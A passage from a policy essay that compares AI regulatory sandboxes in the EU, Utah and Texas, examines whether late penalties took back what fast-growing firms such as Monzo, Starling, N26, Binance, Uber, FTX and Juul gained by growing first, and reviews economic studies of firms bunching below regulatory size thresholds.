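The EU's AI Act requires each member state to run an AI sandbox or share one with other states. Allen gives the original deadline as 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed it by a year. A firm in a sandbox must still obey the Act, but the authorities cannot fine it for breaches during the test if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. It remains liable to anyone it harms.

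This protection is worth little for now. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the developer of such a system faces few fines, and the main attraction of a sandbox is advice. A firm also leaves with an official report on its test. It can use the report as evidence of compliance, and authorities must take it into account favourably. The report could help a firm in the way Brown and Piroska fear, although a high-risk system must still pass the ordinary conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

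Spain started before the deadline, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. It used the experience to write guides that help companies outside the pilot, but the guides don't show whether the 12 systems became safer.

Utah's AI programme, started in 2024, sets the tightest limits of the American schemes. Each agreement must state how many people may use the product, who they are and what safeguards the company will adopt. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic illnesses. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. This requirement is closer to the staged entry Huertas recommends for finance than to a simple waiver.

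The state office in charge also studied mental-health chatbots, and its study contributed to a 2025 Utah law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information.

Texas gives companies more time and fewer fixed limits. Under a law in force since January 2026, an approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a state licence it would otherwise need. The state can't punish the company for breaking rules that the state has waived. The company must report every quarter on the system's performance, its handling of risks and consumer feedback. These reports could eventually provide the data on harm that the British evaluations lacked, if the state publishes enough of them.

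No AI sandbox yet appears to have had an evaluation with a comparison group, as the British programme has. Sandbox time limits still show how much a company could grow before complying. A company that doubles in size every year would grow by about 40 per cent in a six-month FCA test. It could become four times as large in the two years that Utah allows, and eight times as large in the three-year basic period in Texas.

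The SANDBOX Act would allow far more. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. A company could ask the White House science office to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years, renewable up to four times for a total of ten years. At the same rate of growth, the company would grow about a thousandfold in that time. It would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and agencies could object to a waiver. But the science office could overrule an agency's refusal, and could treat the agency's silence as consent if it missed a deadline. An overworked agency might therefore waive a rule without examining the risk.

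The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The lab would temporarily suspend or change particular regulations so that companies could test AI products under supervision, while leaving rules on safety, consumer protection, workers' rights and intellectual property in place. If a test went well, the government could make the change permanent for everyone. Companies outside the lab would then benefit too, but a company that grew under a waiver might never have to pay to comply with the old rule.

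## Did later penalties take back what firms gained by growing first?

Penalties for growing first usually come several years after the growth. A late penalty deters other firms only if it exceeds what the punished firm gained by enough to make up for the chance of never being caught.

The table compares seven firms. Monzo and Starling are British app-based banks, and N26 is a German one. Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Uber ran its London ride service under a licence that the city's transport authority twice refused to renew. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the e-cigarette maker Juul also grew very fast, but FTX collapsed and Juul lost nearly all its value. The table includes them to avoid survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the firms that survived it.

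| Firm | Growth | What it neglected | Time to sanction | Penalty | Revenue or value | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo | 590,000 customers (2018) to 5.8 million (2022) | Checks on new customers | 22 months to a restriction, 6¾ years to the fine | £21.1 million | £1.2 billion annual revenue | Nearly 13 million customers in July 2025 |
| Starling | 43,000 customers (2017) to 3.6 million (2023) | Sanctions screening | 21 months to a restriction, almost 5 years to the fine | £29.0 million | £453 million revenue in 2023 | About 4.6 million accounts in March 2025 |
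| N26 | About 2.5 million customers (2019) to 7 million (2021) | Reports of suspicious payments | About 2 years from first public order to first fine | €4.25 million and €9.2 million, plus a growth cap | About €300 million revenue in 2023 | About 6 million revenue-generating customers |
| Binance | Launch (2017) to largest exchange in the world | Registration, identity checks, sanctions controls | 6¼ years | $4.3 billion | $1.6 billion profit from US users over five years | 42.7% of trading on the ten largest exchanges |
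| Uber in London | Launch (2012) to 3.5 million users (2017) | Crime reporting, driver checks | 5 years from launch to first refusal | No fine; £425,000 in legal costs | No separate London figure | Still operating |
| FTX | Launch (2019) to $32 billion valuation (2022) | Keeping customers' money separate | Collapsed after 3½ years | Bankruptcy; $12.7 billion court order | $32 billion valuation | Closed |
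| Juul | Launch (2015) to about 75% of US retail sales (2018) | Use by teenagers | 7 years from launch to a sales ban, soon suspended | Over $2.5 billion in settlements | $38 billion valuation in 2018 | Authorised in 2025, with a much smaller business |

### Monzo and Starling

Monzo received full banking permissions in April 2017. By December, the FCA had reviewed the bank's defences against financial crime and warned that Monzo was learning too little about its new customers. The breach for which the FCA later fined Monzo began in October 2018, ten months after that warning, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025).

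Monzo wanted to make opening an account as easy as possible. In early 2019 it stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check, and it promoted the change on its website. About 20 per cent of its existing customers had failed the check, as had 47 per cent of those it then considered higher risk. People opened accounts using Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office as their home address. A 2019 internal report described the bank's failure to ask customers why they wanted an account as a "regulatory breach", but Monzo still wasn't asking in August 2020, when it accepted an FCA ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers. Over the next two years it opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the ban.

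The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025. Monzo had annual revenue of £1.2 billion by then, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Fines Monzo $28.5 Million for Accepting ‘Implausible’ Customer Info*, so the fine was about 1.8 per cent of a year's revenue. In early 2018, just after the FCA's warning, Monzo's revenue was £2.7 million. The same fine would have been nearly eight times that and might have closed the bank.

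Starling's worst failure was accidental. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a faulty setting meant that the bank checked customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on Britain's sanctions list. The fault dated from July 2017, but Starling did not find it until January 2023. The bank had also agreed in September 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but then opened 54,359 such accounts. Consultants later found that nobody had told the engineers responsible for changing the bank's systems about the restriction. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

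The FCA calculates a fine in five steps. It takes back any financial benefit that came directly from the breach, adds an amount of up to 20 per cent of the relevant revenue depending on how serious the breach was, adjusts for the firm's conduct, raises the total if it is too low to deter, and gives a discount for settling early.

| Step | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | £0 | £0.96 million, including interest |
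| 15% of relevant revenue | £16.8 million | £167.9 million, cut to £40 million |
| Adjustment for conduct | Plus 20% | None |
| Addition for deterrence | £10 million | None |
| Discount for settling | 30% | 30%, except on the direct benefit |
| Fine | £21.1 million | £29.0 million |

The FCA added £10 million to Monzo's fine because its penalty formula produced only about £0.8 million for breaching the restriction. It worried that if the fine were small, firms might decide that the financial advantages of growth "outweigh the risks of breaching the requirements". For Starling, the formula produced a far larger figure, which the FCA cut by three-quarters because it considered the result disproportionate given previous cases. Without that cut, Starling would have paid about £118 million.

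The FCA measured direct benefit narrowly. For Starling, it counted interest and fees from customers whose accounts broke the restriction, which came to about £18 each, but not the wages the bank saved by employing too few compliance staff. For Monzo, it found no direct benefit, although quick sign-up may have attracted many honest customers too. When a bank grows first, most of its profit comes from honest customers, and it keeps them after paying the fine.

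### Why the penalty-to-revenue ratio is only a rough measure

A fine's share of revenue depends on which year's revenue is used. Starling's fine was 6.4 per cent of its 2023 revenue but 4.2 per cent of the £682 million it earned in the year to March 2024, the last full year before the fine. A fine is also a larger share of profit than of revenue. Monzo's fine equalled roughly a third of the profit of about £60 million it made before tax in its 2025 financial year.

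A more serious problem is that a bank would have earned most of its revenue without the breach. Nobody knows how large Monzo would have become with adequate checks, so the gain can't be measured properly. The FCA put Monzo's relevant revenue at £107 million for the 22 months before the restriction. As a rough estimate, suppose a fifth of that came from the weak checks, matching the share of customers who had failed the address check. That share would be £21.5 million, almost exactly the fine. On this assumption, the fine took back the revenue from those customers during the first part of the breach, but not their revenue over the following five years. The true share could be much lower, since someone who failed one address check might have passed another.

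Delay reduces the value of the fine further. At the deferral model's discount rate of 1 per cent a month, £21.1 million paid 81 months after the breach began is worth £9.4 million at the start. Monzo gained about 5.2 million customers between February 2018 and February 2022, so the undiscounted fine was about £4 for each of them. Its revenue that year was about £27 per customer.

### N26 and the cap on new customers

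In 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, publicly ordered the bank N26 to improve its controls against money laundering. It later fined N26 €4.25 million for filing a large number of suspicious-transaction reports late (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021), and from November 2021 it also limited the bank to 50,000 new customers a month. BaFin blamed the shortcomings in N26's risk management on the bank's rapid growth, and said the cap would free resources for identity checks and monitoring.

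N26 had been signing up 170,000 customers a month, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024). BaFin raised its limit on sign-ups to 60,000 a month in December 2023 and removed it on 1 June 2024, shortly after imposing a second fine of €9.2 million for late reports. If sign-ups had stayed at 170,000 a month without the limit, N26 would have gained about 3.7 million more customers.

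The two fines totaled €13.45 million. N26 had revenue of about €300 million in 2023, or roughly €70 per revenue-generating customer. If half the lost sign-ups had become such customers, N26's revenue would have been about €130 million higher each year, nearly ten times the fines. This estimate of what the cap cost N26 leans high, because fast-growing banks often find that new customers become scarcer and less active.

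Valentin Stalf, then N26's chief executive, gave a much higher estimate. He said the restrictions had cost N26 "billions of euros" through a lower valuation, according to Banking Dive. Investors had valued the bank at €7.7 billion in 2021, but technology valuations fell across the market in 2022 as interest rates rose, so the cap can't account for the whole loss. Stalf also said that competitors had not divided up the market in the meantime. Christian Nagel of Earlybird, an early investor in N26, disagreed in an article carried by BeBeez. He thought the gap between N26 and its competitors had widened, partly because N26's developers had spent two years on compliance instead of new products.

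The cap was expensive, but it did not permanently make N26 a well-run bank. After a special audit in 2024 found serious deficiencies in risk management and lending, BaFin appointed another monitor in December 2025, demanded extra capital and stopped N26 from issuing mortgages in the Netherlands, according to Banking Dive. *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that N26 had by then spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls. The bank is nevertheless growing again. *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden* (Hesse, 2026) reports that it has about six million revenue-generating customers, up from 3.7 million in 2021, and aims for at least twelve million by 2030.

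Other growth caps have had mixed results, because a cap hurts most when it lasts for years and competitors are free to expand. Nigeria's halt on new accounts at OPay and Moniepoint lasted about five weeks and did no visible lasting damage. The US Federal Reserve held the bank Wells Fargo to its 2017 size, about $1.95 trillion of assets, from February 2018 until June 2025 because of scandals that included employees opening accounts without customers' consent. Its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024.

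A limit on growth also has to be easy to check. BaFin could count N26's new customers each month. The FCA's bans at Monzo and Starling applied only to high-risk customers, a category it defined with 19 sub-requirements for one bank and 20 for the other. Both banks broke the bans tens of thousands of times. In the Monzo case, the FCA acknowledged that it generally relies on firms to police such restrictions themselves. The bans hardly slowed either bank, since most new customers were not high-risk. Monzo more than doubled its customer base between February 2022 and April 2025, and it was under restriction for almost all of that time.

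### Binance

Binance deliberately grew without the permission it needed. It served American customers from its launch in 2017 without registering with the Treasury Department, which the law required. For years, it let people trade after giving only an email address. In 2019 it announced that it would block American users, then helped its largest American traders stay by disguising where they were. In a September 2019 chat that the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, wrote that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" and that if Binance had blocked American users from the first day, it would be "not as big as we are today".

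In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.316 billion: a $1.805 billion fine and $2.511 billion in forfeiture. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts its profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022 at over $1.6 billion. The penalty was about 2.7 times that profit. A firm facing the same profit and penalty would have expected to come out ahead only if it put its chance of being punished below 37 per cent, ignoring the delay between the profit and the penalty.

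Those American profits understate what Binance gained from serving Americans illegally. More than 23 per cent of its users in 2017 were in the United States, a larger share than in any other country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world’s largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023). An exchange with many active traders can match buyers and sellers quickly, which attracts more traders everywhere. Some of Binance's profit in other countries therefore depended on its American users, and the settlement let the company keep the market position it had built. In the third quarter of 2026, it handled 42.7 per cent of spot trading (immediate purchases and sales) on the ten largest centralised exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026). Binance says on its website that it has about 330 million users.

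Zhao resigned as Binance's chief executive, agreed to pay a $50 million fine and spent four months in prison in 2024, but kept a large stake in the company. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The White House called the prosecution part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency, while Democrats pointed to Binance's business ties with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The pardon covered only Zhao, and Binance did not get its $4.3 billion back. But it weakened the penalty on Zhao himself, and a small exchange would have found it much harder to attract a president's attention.

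### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private-hire companies, could not impose fines like these. Its main power over Uber was its control of the company's licence. In September 2017, it refused to renew the licence because of how Uber reported serious crimes, checked its drivers' criminal records and medical certificates, and explained software it had used elsewhere to avoid officials.

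By then Uber had about 3.5 million users and 40,000 drivers in London. More than 850,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and the prime minister, Theresa May, called it disproportionate, but TfL did not reverse it. Uber kept operating because the law allows an operator to continue while it appeals. In June 2018, after Uber had improved its reporting and management, a magistrate gave it a 15-month licence with conditions, including regular independent audits. Uber paid TfL's legal costs of £425,000.

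TfL refused again in November 2019. A flaw in Uber's system had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again, kept operating, and won an 18-month licence in September 2020. In 2022, TfL itself granted Uber a 30-month licence.

Uber's user base made it politically difficult for TfL to refuse a licence, but TfL still refused twice. The appeals process did more than the user base to keep Uber operating. Uber had to change its conduct to win each appeal, so the threat of losing its licence had some effect, but it never had to give up the customers it had gained while its checks were inadequate. A regulator that can only grant or refuse a licence has few ways to punish a popular company without taking the service away from its users. TfL and the courts used short licences as an intermediate sanction,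 which made Uber requalify every year or two.

### The firms that did not survive intact

FTX opened in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. It didn't keep customers' money separate from that of Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded. Alameda borrowed billions of dollars of customers' deposits. In November 2022, a news report about Alameda's weak balance sheet and Binance's announcement that it would sell its holdings of FTX's digital token led customers to rush to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them and went bankrupt within days. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

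Regulators had little to do with FTX's collapse, and their penalties came afterwards, so the case is poor evidence that fines deter firms from growing first. It does show that the controls a firm postpones can be the ones that would have kept it in business. In the deferral model, poor controls lower *s*, the chance of survival. Binance also neglected its controls, but its customers could still withdraw their money.

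Juul's history is closer to tiered rules because much of its growth took place during a legal grace period. Its e-cigarette went on sale in 2015. In August 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require authorisation for e-cigarettes, but it let existing products stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. The FDA later pushed the application deadline back to 2022, but a court brought it forward to 2020. By late 2018 Juul had about three-quarters of the American retail market for e-cigarettes, and the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for a 35 per cent stake in Juul.

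The share of high-school students who vaped rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019. Parents, school districts and states sued, accusing Juul of marketing to teenagers, and the company withdrew most of its flavours under pressure. It eventually agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in settlements. The FDA refused to authorise Juul's products in June 2022 and ordered them off the market, but a court suspended the order the next day. By the end of that year Altria valued its stake in Juul at $250 million, 98 per cent less than it had paid.

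The FDA dropped its refusal in 2024 and authorised Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol refills in July 2025. By then it was too late for Juul to recover its old position, as rivals selling disposable e-cigarettes, many of them without authorisation, had taken much of the market. Liability for harm to teenagers cost Juul far more than the licensing process did. A safer product that had grown as fast in the same grace period might have kept its gains.

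We can't tell from either case how often growing first fails. Fraudulent exchanges and e-cigarette makers, like Monzo and Binance, are not a random sample of fast-growing firms, and small firms that regulators stopped early rarely become famous enough to be included in this comparison.

### Evidence from many firms

Studies of share prices avoid some of this selection. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. To estimate the loss from damaged reputation, they took the fall in share value and subtracted the legal penalties and the effect of correcting the accounts. This loss was over 7.5 times as large as the penalties.

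Reputation protects customers and investors much better than it protects anyone else. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), examined British enforcement announcements and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. These losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), also found that companies that violated environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further reputational damage.

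This fits the firms in the table fairly well. FTX lost its customers' money and went out of business. Weak checks at Monzo and Starling mainly put other people at risk, such as the victims of fraudsters who held accounts there, and both banks kept their customers. An AI developer whose model helped criminals attack strangers might also keep its users, in which case deterrence would depend mostly on the legal penalty. However, the share-price studies cover listed companies, and many fast-growing firms are private when they break the rules.

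Market losses alone do not prove deterrence. Shimshack and Ward tested deterrence more directly in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), using water pollution records from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, and most of the reduction came from other mills, whose managers now took the regulator more seriously. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The fines were usually small, but inspectors already had monthly pollution figures from every mill. Starling and Binance, by contrast, were in breach for years before anyone fined them, so other firms had little reason to expect prompt punishment.

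### Why were the penalties not larger?

Low statutory limits on fines explain little of this record. The FCA has no fixed upper limit on its fines, and it chose to reduce Starling's. German law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a bank's annual turnover for serious, repeated or systematic breaches of the money-laundering rules, but N26's larger fine was about 3 per cent of its 2023 revenue. A lack of fining power does help explain Uber's treatment in London, and a low limit would matter under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million, far below the break-even fine in the earlier example.

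Late detection could explain the delay in penalizing Starling, whose sanctions fault lasted five and a half years before the bank itself found it. It doesn't explain the delay for Monzo, because the FCA identified the bank's main weaknesses before the period covered by the fine began. Authorities also knew about Binance long before they penalized it. Better detection alone would not have removed the delay for Monzo or Binance, but authorities could have acted sooner on what they already knew.

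Regulators' reluctance to harm existing customers is the hardest explanation to test because they seldom give it as a reason, so the evidence comes from the sanctions they chose. BaFin limited N26's new customers and left its existing ones alone, the FCA did the same with high-risk accounts, and the Reserve Bank of India let Paytm Payments Bank serve its existing customers for 22 months after banning new ones. A fine large enough to bankrupt a bank would also hurt depositors. But regulators can protect customers without imposing a weak penalty, because a cap on new customers can cost a firm a great deal without interrupting anyone's service.

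Starling's case suggests that precedent is another reason. If a regulator judges whether a fine is proportionate by comparing it with earlier fines, low fines in the past keep later ones low, even when the firms have become much larger.

### Does the fine measure the real punishment?

Announcing the Binance settlement, the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that putting profits over compliance "isn't a path to riches". Regulators can argue that the fine is often the smallest part of what a firm pays. N26 spent more than €100 million on compliance and related systems over two years, more than seven times its two fines combined. Monzo had to submit to an outside reviewer for four years, hire many more financial-crime staff and re-examine its existing customers. After one review of 217,000 people, the bank closed the accounts of 44,163.

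The reply is convincing about growth limits but less so about remediation. N26 would not have lost sign-ups to a growth limit if it had been compliant. But much of what a firm spends on repairing its controls is money it should have spent earlier. In the deferral model, this is the catch-up cost, and it punishes the firm only to the extent that it exceeds what timely compliance would have cost. Some of N26's €100 million must have been catch-up spending, because a bank with millions of customers needs a large monitoring system anyway.

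Personal liability could deter founders who would treat a corporate fine as a business expense, but regulators have used it unevenly. In its notices on Monzo and Starling, the FCA penalised the banks but no individuals. Sifted reported that Stalf gave up the top job at N26 in 2025 after reports that investors were unhappy with its regulatory problems, so the pressure came partly from shareholders. Zhao went to prison, then received a pardon and still owned much of the largest exchange in the world. Of the founders here, only Bankman-Fried lost both his freedom and his fortune, and that was for taking customers' money, not for growing before getting permission.

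## Do firms keep themselves below regulatory thresholds?

Some firms keep their size just below the point where heavier regulatory duties begin, while others, such as Monzo, Binance and Uber, grew quickly and dealt with their regulators later. Economists have studied the firms that limit their size more closely than the fast-growing ones, because limiting size shows up in official statistics. Their findings show how much growth a firm will give up to avoid a heavier tier, and how easily it can influence the number by which its tier is determined.

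### How economists measure bunching

When a researcher counts a country's firms by number of employees, the counts normally fall smoothly as size increases, since small firms outnumber large ones. If heavier duties start at 50 employees, there may be unusually many firms with 48 or 49 employees and unusually few from 50 upwards. To estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, the researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold and extends it through the sizes near the threshold. If the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees and the records show 1,300, the excess is 300 firms.

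The same data can be used to estimate what the heavier duties cost. A firm that would otherwise have 51 employees loses little by stopping at 49, while one that would otherwise have 80 loses a great deal. A firm somewhere between those sizes would do equally well by stopping at 49 or by growing and accepting the duties. The larger that firm would otherwise be, the more the duties must cost.

The result depends on the curve, which is a guess at how many firms there would be at each size without the rule. Firms may also cluster at round numbers for reasons unrelated to regulation, so careful studies check for clusters at the threshold before the rule existed and at round numbers where no duties begin.

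### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known study of this kind concerns French labour law. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a costlier procedure for collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and bases its main estimates on manufacturers.

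The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. At every size above this drop, there were fewer firms than the pattern among smaller firms would predict.

Garicano and colleagues inferred from this lasting shortfall that the duties cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on its whole wage bill, partly offset by a small fixed saving. A firm gained by crossing the threshold only if it could grow to about 59 employees. They estimated that the economy lost 3.4 per cent of GDP, mainly because French wages could not fall far enough to absorb the cost and unemployment rose instead. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3 per cent. These figures leave out possible wider benefits of the rules,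 such as lower public health costs if safety committees prevent accidents.

Later research suggests that many of these firms had more employees than they declared. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a brief from the French policy institute IPP, reports that the peak at 49 disappears when researchers count workers from administrative records instead of using the employer's figure. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, so in practice compliance depended on what the employer declared. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, add that under-declaring carried no substantial penalty. They compared firms on either side of the threshold, followed firms over time, and concluded that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth.

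Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. They also found a fainter drop at 50 workers in payroll data. Their cost estimate depends mostly on the shortfall of firms well above the threshold, which false declarations of 49 workers would not easily explain. But the peak just below the threshold is poor evidence that firms really stayed small.

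### American banks at $10 billion

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks into tiers by assets. A bank that passed $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, answer to a new consumer protection agency and accept a cap on its debit-card fees. More duties began at $50 billion. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, mentions many anecdotes about banks staying below $10 billion or waiting to cross it until they could do so through a big merger.

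Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found an excess of banks just below the Dodd-Frank Act's thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. There was no such excess before the act, or at $20 billion or $40 billion after it, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it. They estimated that the duties at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41 per cent of its annual profits and that those at $50 billion cost a further 0.11 per cent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the estimated total was $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

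Their formula shows how such a modest cost can produce visible bunching. If τ is the cost as a share of profit, then

τ = 1 − (1 + *d*)e^(−*d*),

where *d* is the natural logarithm of the indifferent bank's natural size divided by the threshold. A cost of 0.41 per cent gives a *d* of about 0.093. A bank that would otherwise have almost $11 billion of assets would therefore do equally well by stopping at $10 billion. It would give up nearly 9 per cent of its size to avoid a cost of less than half a per cent of its profits, because profit changes very little when a bank is close to its best size.

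Banks' own estimates of the burden were usually much higher. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate them when lobbying for lighter rules. Still, banks do notice the change when they cross the threshold. Investors Bancorp, a New Jersey company, passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2011. The trade publication Banking Exchange reported that regulators began auditing it around the clock, and that its chief executive counted lost debit-fee income among the costs of growing.

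*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly and charged more for loans. In the simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the largest banks gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks opened. Stricter rules for the top tier can therefore help the firms already in it.

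In 2019 regulators replaced the single $50 billion asset threshold for large banks with four categories, each adding fewer duties than the old threshold had. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that fewer banks then clustered just below $50 billion. Some banks instead clustered below the new thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion, but several grew past them.

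### How a large fintech firm can use a small bank's exemption

The cap on debit-card fees also shows how a business can benefit from a lighter tier without staying small. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. The Durbin Amendment, part of Dodd-Frank, required the Federal Reserve to limit this fee for banks with at least $10 billion of assets, including their affiliates' assets. In 2011 the Fed set the limit at 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, and let banks add one cent if they took steps against fraud. Smaller banks can collect the full fee that the card network sets.

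On a $50 purchase, a large bank receives at most 24.5 cents. If the network's full fee is 1.2 per cent, an invented but plausible figure, a small bank receives 60 cents.

A fintech firm without a banking licence can share the higher fee by working with a small bank. The fintech builds the app and finds the customers, while the bank holds their deposits and issues their cards. The bank collects the full fee and passes much of it to the fintech. Only the assets of the bank and its affiliates determine whether the cap applies. At the rates in the example, a fintech whose customers made two billion $50 purchases a year would generate $710 million more in fees through a small bank than through a large one.

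Chime, an American company that offers accounts through an app, built its business this way. Its partner banks, The Bancorp Bank and Stride Bank, each had less than $10 billion in assets when Chime listed its shares in 2025. Chime's revenue was about $1.7 billion in 2024, mostly from card fees.

*TLDR Financial Threshholds* (2026), an advocacy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, says such partnerships have flourished partly because of the exemption. It also objects that the law treats identical activities unequally. Congress did not tie the $10 billion threshold to inflation, so the number of institutions above it has risen from about 80 to roughly 130.

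The arrangement is lawful, but it fits Fleischer's account of regulatory arbitrage because two economically similar cards earn different fees. In its defence, the fees help pay for accounts without monthly charges, and the exemption still brings business to small banks, as Congress intended. A bunching study would count Chime's partners as ordinary small banks and omit Chime. Counting affiliates' assets stops a large bank from splitting itself into several small ones, but it has no effect on two separately owned companies that sign a contract.

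### Thresholds for audits and merger notices

The American AI tiers mostly add disclosure and audit duties, so two older disclosure rules are closer parallels than French labour law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls, but regulators postponed this duty for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million.

Gao and colleagues found in 2009 that firms acted to stay below this threshold (cited in Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, 2021). Companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news than comparable companies. The threshold was based on market value, so bad news could keep a company in the lighter tier by lowering its share price. The rule was meant to improve the information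 investors received, but it gave managers near the threshold a reason to distort that information.

Merger notification is also a reporting duty, since it doesn't change which mergers are legal. Before it was required, rivals often merged quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities found out, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. In 1976 Congress responded to this way of growing first by requiring firms to notify the government before completing large deals.

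In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for merger notification to $50 million, from between $10 million and $15 million. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared newly exempt deals with deals that the change did not exempt. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) notes that other newly exempt mergers did not rise in the same way, which suggests that competitors were reacting to the loss of scrutiny. It says the change concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over ten years.

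Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that Wollmann's 2019 paper could not show that the extra mergers harmed competition. The criticism is fair, but Wollmann's research on kidney dialysis partly answers it. Microeconomic Insights reports that requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs. Dialysis patients need a clinic nearby, so a merger too small to matter nationally can leave them with one provider. The ratio of benefits to costs may be much lower in other industries.

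Wollmann's result suggests that exempting small firms from reporting can change their behavior as well as save paperwork. The legal standard for mergers stayed the same, but firms behaved differently once the authorities stopped receiving notices. An AI developer in a light tier might also take more risks if it doesn't expect anyone outside the company to read about them.

### Firms that plan to pass through

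Bunching studies count firms that stop growing just below a threshold. They don't count a firm that complies with few rules while it is small and then grows quickly past the threshold, however much it gains from the delay. A tiered regime could therefore still give fast-growing firms an advantage even if a study finds no bunching.

Following individual firms over time gives a better picture. Ballew and colleagues found that American banks approaching $10 billion slowed their growth by taking in deposits less quickly, then sped up as they crossed by buying other banks. They chose larger and riskier banks than they otherwise would have. Of 93 banks that reached $8 billion before 2015, only three remained below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

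Banks usually held back only temporarily, and they earned a lower return on their assets while they tried to stay below the threshold. A bank that crosses it through a large acquisition can spread the new compliance costs over more business, but it may end up with a weaker loan book.

At any threshold where costs jump, the fastest-growing firms have the least reason to hold back. At the cost Alvero and colleagues estimated, a bank that doubled in size every year would take about seven weeks to pass through the range of sizes where holding back is profitable. Garicano and colleagues raise the possibility that size thresholds could push firms towards radical innovations that would take them far past the threshold, but they did not test this.

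Some firms that delay planned growth to stay below a threshold never catch up. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) shows how small delays accumulate. In a hypothetical economy where 10 per cent of small firms become large each year and 10 per cent of large firms become small, half the firms are large in the long run. If a threshold deters a third of the small firms that would have grown each year, that share falls to 40 per cent, even though few firms may be waiting near the threshold at any one time.

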